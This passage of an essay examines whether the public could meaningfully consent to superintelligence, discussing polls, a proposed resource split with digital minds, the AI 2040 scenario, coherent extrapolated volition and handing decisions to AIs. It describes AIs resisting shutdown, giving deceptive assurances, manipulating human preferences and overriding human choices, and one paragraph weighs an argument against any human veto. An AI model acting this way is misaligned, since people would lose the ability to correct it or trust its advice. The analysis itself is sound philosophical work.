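- Under aligned control, it guesses that she needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it does not wait for an order, and stops at a gym because it believes she would benefit from a workout.

A voter could understand that delegating decisions to a superintelligence would mean she no longer chose society's future, even though she could not predict what that future would be.

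Consent to building superintelligence is possible in principle. Someone who knew that the worst outcomes were catastrophic, that experts disagreed enormously, that some risks had not yet been identified and that she could never withdraw would understand a good deal about what she was agreeing to. She would be consenting to the risk without approving of every outcome.

### Steam engines and viruses

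Yampolskiy's argument may also prove too much. Nobody consented to the steam engine or the internet, and nobody could have predicted what either would do. If a technology is unethical whenever people cannot understand its consequences, almost every important invention was an unethical experiment.

The steam engine's makers could explain how it worked, as one reply points out, but this is not very relevant because the worst surprises came from what the engines did to cities and the climate. History is also less reassuring than the objection assumes, and perhaps people should have been asked more often. Early factories injured many people who had little choice about working in them, and the coal that powered them helped to warm the planet for generations who had no say.

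A better reply is that the need for consent depends on the stakes. Steam engines spread over decades, and each generation could pass laws about boilers and working hours after seeing what went wrong. Yampolskiy instead compares superintelligence to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus more infectious or more dangerous to study it. He argues that nobody should create something they do not control that could kill large numbers of people. The reply works, but it changes the argument. Being incomprehensible is no longer enough to make superintelligence wrong to build, and the objection now depends largely on how likely and how permanent the harm is.

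Gain-of-function research also raises a difficulty for the third premise. People who live near a virus laboratory are at risk, but they are not its research subjects, and the scientists do not ask for their consent. Governments protect them with safety rules and licences. US federal regulations define research as a systematic investigation designed to produce or contribute to generalisable knowledge, and they count someone as a human subject only if an investigator studies her or uses her private information. A company that builds a more capable product is usually not doing research in this sense. Under these regulations, most people would therefore be bystanders to the creation of superintelligence.

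Being a bystander does not weaken a person's moral claim to be asked. Research participants need to give consent because someone else wants to expose them to a risk, often for other people's benefit, and may be too invested in the project to judge it fairly. These reasons could also apply to someone who has never used an AI product. Superintelligence would call for unusually robust consent by the factors that Eyal lists. But governments cannot ask each person for permission before making public policy, so a vote or a law has to serve some of the purposes of a signed consent form in a hospital.

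Buying AI products is not a substitute for that vote. A customer who agrees to a chatbot's terms has not given the company permission to build a system that could replace her government.

### Whether refusing is better informed

Yampolskiy said on The Great Simplification that he wants a permanent ban on general superintelligence because he thinks a pause would not be enough. People would still have "narrow" AI, such as a system that only predicts how proteins fold. When the host asked whether humanity could stop at narrow AI, Yampolskiy answered that not doing things is very easy.

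Stopping may be harder than that. Yampolskiy himself says a company that stops alone will be replaced by its competitors, so the United States and China would both have to press their leading developers to stop. A country that voted against superintelligence might still have to live with one built elsewhere. And if the ban worked, some people might die of diseases that a superintelligence could have cured. Voters would need to know this before they approved a ban.

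So refusing would also lead to an unknown future, but one that humans could understand better. Without superintelligence, the most powerful decision-makers would still be humans, whose motives are familiar, and inventions would come from research that at least some humans could follow. People could also change their minds, since a later parliament can repeal even a ban called permanent, whereas it may be impossible to switch off a superintelligence that resists being switched off. The delay would still be irreversible for anyone who died in the meantime.

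A voter who refuses usually knows more about what she is choosing than one who accepts, and she has a better chance of correcting a mistake. That does not make refusal the right answer, because a person with little to lose may reasonably prefer the larger gamble.

Research ethics also requires people to understand a trial before they consent to it, but not before they refuse. A volunteer can decline because she dislikes the waiting room, and nobody may enrol her on the grounds that she did not understand what she was refusing. Consent requires understanding because it removes a protection that refusal leaves in place. This rule fits superintelligence as long as someone who wants to build it needs the public's permission. It fits less well if the public proposes to ban something that other people want, since the ban restricts those people too and needs its own justification.

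### What people have been asked so far

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably.

The second condition is much easier to meet than informed consent. A public could enthusiastically support superintelligence after a year of skilful advertising or many conversations with persuasive AI. The first condition helps because it would give people reliable information before anyone measured their support. But the statement did not specify how to measure buy-in, or whether supporters had to understand what they were supporting.

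Pollsters have mostly asked Americans about their worries. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) reported that 64 per cent of US adults thought so, including majorities of both parties, and 8 per cent thought AI was developing too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, included in Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026), 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

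The wording limits what these answers can show about consent. AP-NORC's question was about speed, so someone who wants superintelligence built carefully over thirty years could give the same answer as someone who never wants it built. Quinnipiac's question was about concern, and a patient can be very concerned about an operation she has agreed to. Neither question asked people to permit or refuse anything, or tested what they knew. The respondents were also all in one country.

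The polls are evidence against any claim that the public has silently agreed. If most people think development is already too fast, a company cannot reasonably treat a lack of mass protest as permission to speed up.

Some politicians want to refuse consent on the public's behalf. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026). Congress has not passed the bill. In November, Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

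A vote in Congress or in a referendum can grant or withhold permission, which a poll cannot do. But a vote count doesn't show what the voters understood, so someone would still have to test whether they knew both what could go wrong and whether anyone could stop it.

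## A proposed split of resources between humans and digital minds

A vote on whether to build superintelligence could be a yes-or-no question, but a vote on how to divide resources afterwards would need figures. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) suggest that people might do very well with one ten-thousandth of all resources, provided they could keep that share. They were writing about ethics and policy, not about a vote, but their proposal is specific enough that people could be asked to consent to it.

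### Why digital minds might have the stronger claim

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick described "utility monsters", imaginary beings that gain far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. He used them to argue against utilitarians, who want as much total well-being as possible and would seemingly have to sacrifice everyone to the monsters. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers could build such beings, which they prefer to call super-beneficiaries, and describe several ways this could happen.

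Humans need nine months to produce a baby, but a computer can copy a mature digital mind as soon as there is hardware to run it. Digital minds could therefore vastly outnumber humans within a fraction of a human lifetime, and their combined claim on resources would grow with their numbers.

Digital minds could also live on fewer resources than humans, since they need no food and a virtual house costs less than a brick one. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as many months of life.

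Speed would let each digital mind get more well-being from its share of resources. Computer chips run millions of times faster than neurons fire, so with enough hardware a digital mind might think thousands of times faster than a person. If it experienced a thousand years in one calendar year, Shulman and Bostrom would count all thousand when adding up its well-being.

Digital minds might also enjoy their lives more than humans do. Human pleasures wear off through boredom and tolerance because evolution shaped them to promote reproduction, not happiness. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chance of having more offspring, while no single meal matters nearly as much, so selection would favor making the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures. An engineer designing a digital mind could leave out boredom and perhaps make its pleasures as intense as the worst human agony.

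*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post written for Arb Research, lists eleven problems with the paper. Copying would increase the number of digital minds without making them better at turning resources into well-being. The claim that they would be cheap to run relies on little more than the falling price of hardware. A mind that never tired of a pleasure might get stuck repeating it. Comparing the intensity of pleasures in different minds is also notoriously hard.

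Shulman and Bostrom can answer that only one of their routes has to work. The cost of living seems the most promising route, because engineers could eventually measure how much energy a digital mind uses, while measuring how good its life is would be much harder.

People who reject utilitarianism would still face a problem. If a government paid everyone an equal basic income, and digital minds with an equal claim to it multiplied, the payment would soon fall below what a human needs to survive. If each mind also had a vote, digital minds would control taxes and property law. The Arb Research critic replies that equal treatment does not require equal payments, since disabled people already receive benefits that others do not. Governments could pay humans more because they need more. This addresses the size of each payment, but the government would still run out of money if the number of recipients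 kept growing.

### Three ways to divide everything

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies, and estimate how good the compromise would be by two standards.

| Policy | By total well-being | By ordinary human standards |
|---|---|---|
| All resources to humans | Far below the best | Best |
| All resources to super-beneficiaries | Best | Dire |
| 99.99% to super-beneficiaries, 0.01% to humans | About 99.99% as good as the best | Perhaps more than 90% as good as the best |

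The compromise is attractive to anyone unsure which standard is right, because it gives up little by either one. It might also stop the two sides from fighting over all the resources. Shulman and Bostrom would add measures against creating minds that suffer as efficiently as super-beneficiaries flourish, even if humans lose something as a result.

The 99.99 per cent figure follows from simple arithmetic if well-being rises in proportion to resources. The 90 per cent figure is much less certain. Shulman and Bostrom say only that it "may" be right, given the astronomical wealth that digital minds could create. The Arb Research critic complains that they never explain the figure, and guesses that it relies on diminishing returns, since a person who already has everything she wants gains little from more. But the critic also points out that Bostrom suggested in an earlier paper, *Astronomical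 Waste*, that people might invent new and very expensive ways to live well.

*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a 2026 post on the LessWrong forum about dividing up space, argues that people soon tire of bigger mansions but not necessarily of more years of life. With advanced technology, a person's lifespan might grow almost in proportion to the energy she controlled. A voter who valued each extra year equally, however many she had already lived, would then consider the compromise about one ten-thousandth as good as a future in which humans kept everything. Few people would probably value their ten-millionth year as much as the earlier ones, but each voter can judge this by her own values, without an expert.

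### Reading the split as a consent form

Voters would find some terms of the compromise much easier to understand than others.

| What the voter needs to know | Who could understand the answer |
|---|---|
| What will humans receive? | Most adults, if the form is well written |
| Will the guarantee hold? | Specialists in AI, security and law, up to a point |
| Are the recipients conscious? | Specialists, who disagree |
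| What will the other 99.99% be used for? | Possibly nobody |

The guaranteed minimum is the easiest part of the split to explain, because the consent form can describe it in terms of housing, medicine and income. But a percentage does not guarantee any particular amount. Divided equally, 0.01 per cent of today's world economy would give each person on Earth less than two dollars a year. The share is generous only if the forecasts of enormous growth are right, so a careful voter would ask for a fixed amount as well.

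She should also ask who counts as human, since people might copy their minds into computers to claim extra shares. Shulman and Bostrom suggest rules for this kind of problem, such as requiring people to post a bond to cover the needs of any minds they create, or to share their voting power with their copies. They think such rules would be fair to digital minds if humans would accept the same rules for themselves, supposing they could reproduce as quickly.

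Shulman and Bostrom think making the guarantee last is harder than describing a future in which both groups do well. The humans who depended on it would eventually be a tiny minority among faster, more capable machines. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, shows what enforcement might involve. If someone seized a galaxy that belonged to humans, the neighbours might not find out for millions of years. Forethought therefore proposes that every spacecraft leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent guard. The guard would stay more powerful than anyone in the new colony and enforce a short list of rules, including property rights.

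Forethought acknowledges that if all the guards were identical, a single bug could affect every colony, but that using many different designs would raise the chance that one was faulty. It would probably oppose the scheme without strong assurance that the guards would enforce only the agreed rules. *On owning galaxies* is more sceptical, and attributes the belief that property rights will survive the arrival of superintelligence to a lack of imagination. A voter could follow this debate in outline, but she could not inspect the guards' software and might not find anyone who could inspect it fully.

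Consciousness is difficult in a different way, because most voters would understand the question but nobody could settle it for them. Shulman and Bostrom assume that a suitably designed AI could be conscious. They also propose a principle of non-discrimination, under which two minds with the same functions and conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. The Arb Research critic notes that someone could accept this principle and still deny digital minds any rights, because some philosophers defend theories on which only things with biological neurons are conscious.

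If those philosophers are right, voters might give nearly everything to machines that feel nothing. Humans would still receive their share, so the mistake need not make them poorer. But many people might vote yes mainly because they falsely believed that digital minds would benefit.

Perhaps no one, including the digital minds, could predict how the remaining 99.99 per cent would be used. If digital minds thought a thousand times faster than people, they would live through 30,000 years of their own history in the first thirty years after the vote, about six times as long as humans have kept written records. Even if they described their plans honestly on the day of the vote, those plans might be a very poor guide to what they eventually did with the resources.

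Voters may not need to know what digital minds would do with their share of resources, just as a person can sell a field without knowing what the buyer will grow. On Manson and O'Neill's account of consent as a waiver, it could be enough that voters understood which claims they were giving up. But a seller would still care if the buyer planned to build a bomb factory there, and voters could reasonably limit what the recipients did near Earth or to other minds. They would then be consenting to unknown uses within limits they had chosen.

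### How likely the guarantee would have to be

An example shows how much a voter's decision could depend on a fact she cannot check. The quantities and scores are invented for illustration.

Suppose that the energy available to people and digital minds reaches a billion times the sunlight falling on Earth, or a little under half of the Sun's output. *How to make the future better* also mentions a billionfold increase in energy, as an example of what a country might gain by claiming resources in the solar system. The human share of 0.01 per cent would be 100,000 times the sunlight falling on Earth. If eight billion people divided it equally, each would have roughly a tenth of the energy that all of humanity uses now.

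A voter gives a future in which humans keep everything a score of 1. Following Shulman and Bostrom, she gives the split 0.9 if the guarantee holds. She gives a broken guarantee 0. She gives refusal 0.5, perhaps because she thinks it equally likely to lead to the best result or the worst. Let *p* be the chance that the guarantee holds. Accepting is then worth:

0.9*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 0.9*p*

She should accept if 0.9*p* is greater than 0.5, so *p* must be more than 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 56 per cent.

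The 0.9 estimate depends on how quickly the benefits of wealth diminish. Suppose that each tenfold increase in energy over what humanity uses today adds the same benefit. In the solar system, keeping all the energy would give humans about 13 such increases, and the split would give them about 9, so they would get 9 ÷ 13, or 0.69, of the benefit. With the energy of 20 billion galaxies, they would get about 30 ÷ 34, or 0.88. Shulman and Bostrom's estimate is therefore more plausible for a civilisation spread across the universe than for one confined to the solar system.

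Changing one score at a time moves the threshold a long way.

| Change to the example | Chance needed that the guarantee holds |
|---|---|
| None | 56% |
| The split scores 0.69 | 72% |
| Refusal scores 0.8 | 89% |
| Refusal scores 0.2 | 22% |
| A broken guarantee scores −1 | 79% |

A voter who cannot afford medicine might assign refusal a value of 0.2 and accept a guarantee that is more likely to fail than to hold. Her neighbour, who likes life as it is, might want near certainty that it will hold. Both could be fully informed and still vote differently.

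Voters can supply most of the scores themselves, because the scores express what they care about. But they would have to get *p*, the probability that the guarantee will be honoured, from an adviser, who may be dishonest in the same cases where the guarantee is weak. Suppose a voter starts with *p* at 50 per cent and asks an AI whether the AI systems in charge will honour the guarantee. The adviser will say yes if they will, but if it was built in the same way as those systems and has the same aims, it might also say yes if they won't. If it would say yes either way, its answer leaves her at 50 per cent, below the 56 she needs. Only an independent check, one likely to give a different answer if the guarantee were worthless, should change her mind.

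### The space treaty in *AI 2040*

*AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes a world in which people have years of AI advice before they settle such terms. The group had predicted in *AI 2027* that a race to build superintelligence would end in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. It now recommends "Plan A", in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid the race, make AI research public and delay superintelligence until 2040. The group says this is not a forecast.

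The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, summarises it in *Introducing Plan A*. In the mid-2030s, developers pause at AI about as capable as the best human minds. Voters, politicians and journalists consult a wide range of AI advisers. Around 2040, once experts are very certain that AI systems share human aims, people give those systems the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while human leaders, including the US president and China's paramount leader, still run day-to-day policy. Superintelligence follows and helps governments plan humanity's future in space. An epilogue and a supplement on space governance describe this plan for space, in which delegates with superintelligent assistants negotiate a treaty.

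The scenario would remove some of the pressure that makes consent doubtful. Everyone would receive a dividend from the AI economy, worth $25,000 a year in 2033 and $1.6 million a year by 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. Few people with that income would have to accept a bad treaty, whereas residents of a declining mining town might feel they had to accept whatever a developer offered. People would also have had years to learn how far they could rely on AI advice about smaller matters.

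The order of events is more worrying, because people hand over the final say on weapons before they settle the treaty. If the AI systems turned out not to share human aims, the delegates could hardly refuse the terms. Negotiating earlier would keep refusal possible, but the delegates would have less capable advisers and know less about what they were dividing.

The treaty would forbid slavery and torture, but the supplement acknowledges that advanced AI might have to think a good deal to define them precisely. In *AI 2040 Plan A*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, a commenter sharply criticized the advice itself, asking why, if AI could solve that problem, the delegates would not first ask it to solve the rest of moral philosophy. The commenter also objected that the scenario never explains how AI became good at philosophy.

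One of the scenario's authors largely agreed, replying that handing such problems to AI was basically right and that the details were meant to show what the solutions might look like. But the author thought making AI good enough at philosophy might be very difficult, and wished the team had considered this more carefully.

A ban on torturing digital minds might depend on which computations are painful, a question voters would have to leave to AI even though the ban looks easy to understand. If delegates signed before the AI had worked out the answer, they would be agreeing to a word whose meaning somebody else would fill in later, much as the chiefs at Waitangi did with *kāwanatanga*. If they waited for the answer, they might be approving a definition they could not check. Writing down some clear examples of what the ban must cover would help, so that no later definition could leave them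 out.

*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* criticizes how the treaty would divide space among humans. It says people would receive claims to space that they could sell for property on Earth, so the rich could buy galaxies from the poor and keep them forever. The post accepts that even the poor would be rich by present standards, but argues that someone with one galaxy might die a thousand times sooner than someone with a thousand. It also warns that people who expect this outcome will grab whatever they can beforehand, and may fight safety measures that delay when they receive their share.

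A participant in *AI 2040 Plan A* doubted that many people would sell their claims, because there might not be enough money on Earth to tempt them. But that depends on whether owners know what their claims are worth. After the Soviet Union collapsed, ordinary Russians received vouchers for shares in state companies, and many sold them cheaply to people who soon controlled whole industries. The supplement considers making owners wait before selling a claim, which could prevent some rash sales, but waiting a year would not help much if nobody learned what a galaxy was worth during that time.

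### Permanent terms and changing values

People can validly agree to things they cannot undo. Patients consent to amputations, and living donors give kidneys. Permanence would therefore not void an agreement to divide resources, though it is a reason to demand better understanding and stronger evidence.

The law forbids some permanent bargains, such as selling oneself into slavery, however well people understand them. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* uses this comparison to argue that people should not be able to sell the resources that determine how long they live. Most countries ban organ sales, and Americans cannot sign away their Social Security benefits. A guaranteed minimum could likewise be impossible to sell. People would lose some freedom to trade, but a lender could not take a person's share after one bad investment.

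Giving up 99.99 per cent of resources that humans have never owned is not much like slavery, though giving up all power to enforce the agreement is closer to it. One commenter on the post argues that "Property is power", because people who have more can use it to change the laws and take more still. If that is right, humans who accept a tiny share of resources may also be accepting a tiny share of influence. A consent form that promised them a comfortable income without mentioning this possible loss of influence would omit a material fact.

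Permanent agreements are worse when they are made in haste. *Carving up the future* gives the example of Spain and Portugal, which agreed on a line dividing the Americas between them within 15 months of Columbus's return from his first voyage in March 1493. They had no maps of the Americas, and Columbus insisted until his death that he had reached Asia. Brazilians still speak Portuguese because of that agreement. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends delaying decisions about space and making new global arrangements explicitly temporary.

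By the time a temporary agreement expired, digital minds might be so numerous and powerful that humans would get worse terms, a risk that Spain and Portugal did not face. If the human minimum could be renegotiated, humans could lose it, so it would make sense to fix it permanently and divide the remaining resources slowly. The supplement to *AI 2040* considers giving out a tenth of space resources at once, another tenth after a century and another after a millennium. Voters would then need to understand only the permanent protections and the first tenth, and later generations could correct a bad rule before it applied to everything. But if people could copy themselves, they might do so to claim more in the next round, so the agreement would need a rule about copies from the start.

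Later generations might also want different things. Suppose that forty years after the vote most people think owning property is childish and are happy to live on less. This change would neither void the original agreement nor show that the original voters had chosen well, because consent depends on what people understood and wanted when they gave it.

A second vote to give up the minimum might be valid if people's views had changed through ordinary argument and experience. But if digital minds had spent those forty years shaping human tastes to escape the guarantee, the vote would not be free, and the first agreement should stand. Voters could ask for a term that forbids such campaigns. It would be hard to enforce, because digital minds might be much better at persuasion than any human, and the people they had persuaded would be the least likely to complain.

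Some voters might try to protect themselves by fixing their values in advance. A commenter in *AI 2040 Plan A* expects religious believers to tell their AI assistants to keep them faithful, and others to do the same to prove their loyalty. Another participant thinks this would affect only a small part of the future, and suggests a rule that people must have some idea of what they would be giving up before they make such a commitment. An assistant that kept its owner's values fixed could protect her from manipulation, but it might also keep good arguments from her, and she would have to agree to this before she knew what those arguments were.

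### Digital minds built to agree

The people who create digital minds could also shape those minds' preferences. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that humans might secure their share by creating a large majority of contented digital minds that want to uphold it. Those minds would design their successors to want the same.

Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that this looks suspicious. They ask how people would react to a plan to engineer children's genes to give them particular loyalties. Few people mind when parents teach children to respect their elders, but children can argue with that lesson and sometimes reject it. They have no chance to object to a genetic change before it is made.

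Shulman and Bostrom offer two reasons to judge digital minds differently, though they do not claim to have settled the matter. First, parents can leave a child's genes alone, but a programmer has no natural default. She has to give the mind some preferences, and might reasonably choose ones that lead to good results. Second, an engineered child might have deeper wishes that clashed with the implanted loyalty, and feel guilty or thwarted all her life. Programmers might be able to avoid such conflicts in a digital mind, or make its respect for humans a small part of its character that left it free to pursue other things.

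Their reasons help to show that digital minds need not suffer under the arrangement, but not that they have consented to it. If programmers could make a mind equally happy with 99.99 per cent of resources or with none, its agreement would be no evidence that the terms were fair, and the terms would need another defence. Shulman and Bostrom offer one by analogy. They observe that societies think it right to protect minorities that are expensive to support, and their examples include disabled people, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. Digital minds could find that argument convincing or not, regardless of who had programmed them.

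Humans also have a selfish reason to be careful about counting built-in agreement as consent. If it counted, a powerful AI could alter people's preferences until they welcomed a smaller share, and then say that they had consented. Shulman and Bostrom could reply that altering an existing person overrides values she already has, while a new mind has none to override. That reply works for minds that programmers create from scratch, but not when developers retrain an existing digital mind to stop objecting.

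Programmers could build minds with a general respect for fair agreements, instead of loyalty to this one, and then ask them what they thought of the terms. Because the minds could say no, their answers would mean more, but the human share would be less secure. In the worked example, a voter should accept only if the guarantee has at least a 56 per cent chance of holding, and she could not estimate that chance without knowing whether the digital minds would be free to reject the terms.

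## Letting better-informed judgment decide in people's place

A voter deciding on Shulman and Bostrom's split would have to judge a guarantee she could not check, made on behalf of minds she might not understand. Some writers would avoid asking her by acting on what people would want if they knew more, postponing the decision until they do, or letting wiser AI systems decide. Each proposal might produce better decisions than a vote, but it is less clear that anyone would have consented to them.

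### Acting on what people would want

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has worked on the risks of advanced AI since around 2000, made the best-known proposal for using people's better-informed wishes. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), he asks what the makers of a superintelligence should tell it to do if they could reliably get it to do anything. He starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but his "volition" is for box B, because he would have asked for B if he had known where the diamond was.

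An AI would do the same for everyone alive, roughly as follows:

1. It models each person's mind.
2. It works out what each person would want if she knew more, thought faster, were more the person she wished to be, and had "grown up farther together" with everyone else.
3. It looks for wishes that many of these improved people share and few strongly oppose.
4. It acts on those wishes, and leaves matters open where the answers are unpredictable.

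Under this approach, a strong, consistent wish held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent.

Yudkowsky uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. At a short distance, she would readily agree once she heard the explanation. At a medium distance, she would need a long education first, and at a long distance she would find the result incomprehensible. If the distance is short, somebody could explain the proposal and ask her. The AI's predictions are most useful when the distance is long, but then she could not recognise the predicted wishes as her own.

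Yudkowsky first planned to make the AI cautious about acting on distant wishes. If people's much wiser future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can follow, that would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but a good reason to stop them from destroying it. Research ethics likewise requires people to understand more to consent than to refuse. But within days, Yudkowsky decided that this rule might not belong in the initial design, because requiring so much agreement could make the programmers' first mistakes hard to correct.

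The design does include ways to change or end the AI's role. The AI would ask what people wanted it to become, and the answer might be a constitution, a legislature or nothing. If people's improved selves objected to the whole method, it would replace itself or shut down. Yudkowsky also considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He worried that such a judge might block moral progress, as someone from 1800 might have if shown a future with interracial marriage. Arbital's later restatement, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, recommends the method only to people who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with complicated goals.

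The method replaces consent, because the AI would study people without asking their permission. Yudkowsky thinks this would be wrong between humans. In his view, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, others should accept his answer, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to know Fred's volition better than Fred does. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence needs different rules, partly because people predict one another badly and like to interfere. Better predictions would solve the first problem without changing Fred's answer.

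### Waiting before anything permanent

The philosopher Toby Ord would leave the decision with people and give them more time. In *The Precipice* (2020), he proposes that humanity first make itself safe from catastrophe and then hold a "Long Reflection" on which future it wants. *For A Deep Reflection* opens with the passage containing this proposal. The philosopher William MacAskill later wrote that it would be worth spending many centuries on this reflection before locking in values or spreading across the stars. Goldstein and Salib cite his view in *Liberalism Forever*, an August 2026 paper critical of the Long Reflection.

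In a long reflection, people would forbid only irreversible steps and carry on with research, argument and ordinary politics. Real people would decide at the end, with a better understanding than people have now. But after several centuries, they would not be the people alive today. Today's voters could consent to the delay, and perhaps to the rules for ending it, but not to whatever their descendants chose.

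*For A Deep Reflection* says that Ord did not mean the idea as an exact plan, and that freezing progress for a thousand years is not feasible. It proposes a shorter version, in which AI-assisted thinking achieves more in a few years than humans could in a thousand. This would greatly reduce the losses from waiting. But humans would not learn all that philosophy in a few years, so they might end up with conclusions and an AI's assurance that the reasoning was sound. One reader objects that errors multiply in a long chain of reasoning unless people test it against the world, and would rather humanity reflect while expanding into space.

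MacAskill's more recent idea, "viatopia", is a society that is well placed to steer itself towards a wonderful future but has not settled what that future is. It would have material abundance, scientific knowledge, little risk of catastrophe and many options still open. Voters could understand most of these features and agree to them, but they could not do the same with a finished utopia.

His formal definition is less helpful to them because it requires a society's expected value to be at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, which no voter could measure. Goldstein and Salib also show that the definition does not settle how to reach such a society. Suppose that a few well-meaning people could end democracy, with a 20 per cent chance of producing a society worth 50 per cent of the maximum, while a liberal society would certainly reach 45 per cent. The coup is worth only 10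 per cent in expectation (0.2 × 50), yet it offers the only chance of a formal viatopia. A sensible viatopian would presumably choose the liberal society, but the definition does not require anyone's agreement to the route.

### Handing decisions to tested AIs

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, written during a visit to Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that people should eventually let AI systems make most high-stakes decisions, once the systems meet six conditions. The essay argues that AI systems could become more virtuous and far more intelligent than people, and fast enough to manage a period of very rapid change.

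| Condition | What people would look for |
|---|---|
| Alignment | Strong evidence of no hidden schemes, from good behaviour when the AI could misbehave or from inspecting its inner workings |
| Philosophical aptitude | Professional philosophers judge it better than the best humans |
| No lock-in | It will revise its values in response to new evidence |
| Coherence | Its preferences are stable and change only for good reasons |
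| Intelligence | It is capable enough for the particular decisions it receives |
| Testing | It has done well on smaller matters, such as running a company, and then as an adviser on large ones |

The AIs would then pursue whatever is objectively right. If nothing is, they would seek a compromise between the moral theories that people would hold after ideal reflection. This would work like a parliament in which each theory gets seats in proportion to its hypothetical supporters. If half of humanity would come to believe in maximising total well-being, for example, that theory would get half the seats.

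Bentham's Bulldog answers the worry that giving AIs power would disenfranchise humans by noting that democracies already hand power to representatives, and that few people mind excluding children from voting. Humans could also keep control of the solar system while AIs managed the rest of space, much as in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise. And if digital minds vastly outnumbered humans, leaving humans in charge might disenfranchise far more beings. This last reply is serious for anyone who thinks digital minds could matter morally. The comparison with representatives is weaker, because voters can usually understand what a politician has done and remove her at the next election.

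The essay also opposes giving humans a permanent veto, comparing it to letting a chess novice overrule the former world champion Magnus Carlsen. But Carlsen and the novice both want to win, and a lost game does no lasting harm. When mistakes are permanent, even a clumsy veto can be worth having. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI proposes 100 measures, of which 98 would each gain 1 point and two are disasters that would each lose 100. Without a veto, the total is 98 − 200 = −102. If voters wrongly block 30 good measures but also block one disaster, the total is 68 − 100 = −32. If they block the same 30 but recognise neither disaster, the total is −132, which is worse than having no veto. The value of a veto therefore depends largely on whether people can recognise a disaster in advance, even if the AI is nearly always right.

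Bentham's Bulldog also argues that humans should not be left in charge because they would ignore the AIs' most important advice. People who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely stop eating it, and most people would probably dismiss a recommendation to take wild animal suffering seriously. If this is true, as it may well be, a handover would make the greatest difference where people would have said no. They could still consent to the handover itself, knowing that they would dislike some of the results, but they would not be consenting to each result.

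### Hypothetical consent and unconscious patients

The philosopher John Rawls defended his principles of justice by asking what people would agree to if none of them knew their own place in society. Ronald Dworkin objected in 1975 that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, not even a weak one. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, is not sure that this is fair to Rawls, but takes the objection seriously. The worry is that consent people would have given cannot replace consent they actually gave, just as a thirsty person cannot drink water that would have been there in other circumstances.

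Hypothetical consent can also seem redundant. A doctor gives an unconscious woman a blood transfusion because she would have agreed to it. She would have agreed because she wants to live and go on with the things she cares about. Those wishes already seem like good reasons for treating her, whatever she would have said.

Enoch thinks hypothetical consent still matters sometimes, and compares two unconscious patients who would both refuse a transfusion if they were awake. One is a Christian Scientist whose faith is central to her life. The other is terrified of the procedure and wishes he weren't. Most people would treat the man without much hesitation, but giving the woman blood would violate a commitment she identifies with. The doctor has reason to hold back because the commitment is hers, and would have the same reason if she belonged to a different religion that forbade transfusions.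 So her hypothetical refusal is not redundant, because the doctor responds to it without having to accept her reasons.

Enoch calls this concern "non-alienation" and distinguishes it from "sovereignty", which is about who has the last say. If his daughter won't pass him the salt because she worries about his health, she does not threaten his deepest commitments. But it is his dinner, so she should pass the salt if he insists, even if a better-informed version of him would have declined it.

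Politics involves both concerns, but Enoch is especially confident that sovereignty matters there. A dictatorship that governed in line with everyone's deepest commitments would still be a dictatorship. He concludes that hypothetical consent cannot make political authority legitimate. If he is right, coherent extrapolated volition could at best protect people from a future that clashed with what they care about most. Yudkowsky could reply that people would decide by direct vote once their decisions matched their volitions, but the AI's method would determine when they matched.

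Actual consent can also mislead. *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (Enoch, 2020) starts from the view that actual consent is both extremely important and often suspicious. If voters were manipulated into saying yes, their consent deserves little weight, but the remedy is to stop the manipulation and ask them again, if that is still possible.

When a patient cannot decide for herself, doctors may ask a relative or an appointed representative what she would have chosen, based on what she has said and how she has lived. This is called substituted judgment. If there is too little evidence of her wishes, they decide according to her best interests instead.

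Substituted judgment lasts only while the patient cannot decide for herself. If she wakes up and can follow the discussion, the doctors ask her. Her representative also has to follow the values she actually has. A son would exceed his role if he said that his mother had always refused transfusions but would have given up her religion if she had read more philosophy. Yudkowsky's AI, by contrast, would have to consider that kind of possibility.

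Even when a question is beyond any human, voters differ from an unconscious patient in two ways. The patient has a representative who can understand the choice on her behalf, whereas no human could do this for the voters. The voters can also still answer simpler questions, such as whether to delay the decision or which outcomes to rule out, and it would be odd to treat them as if they couldn't.

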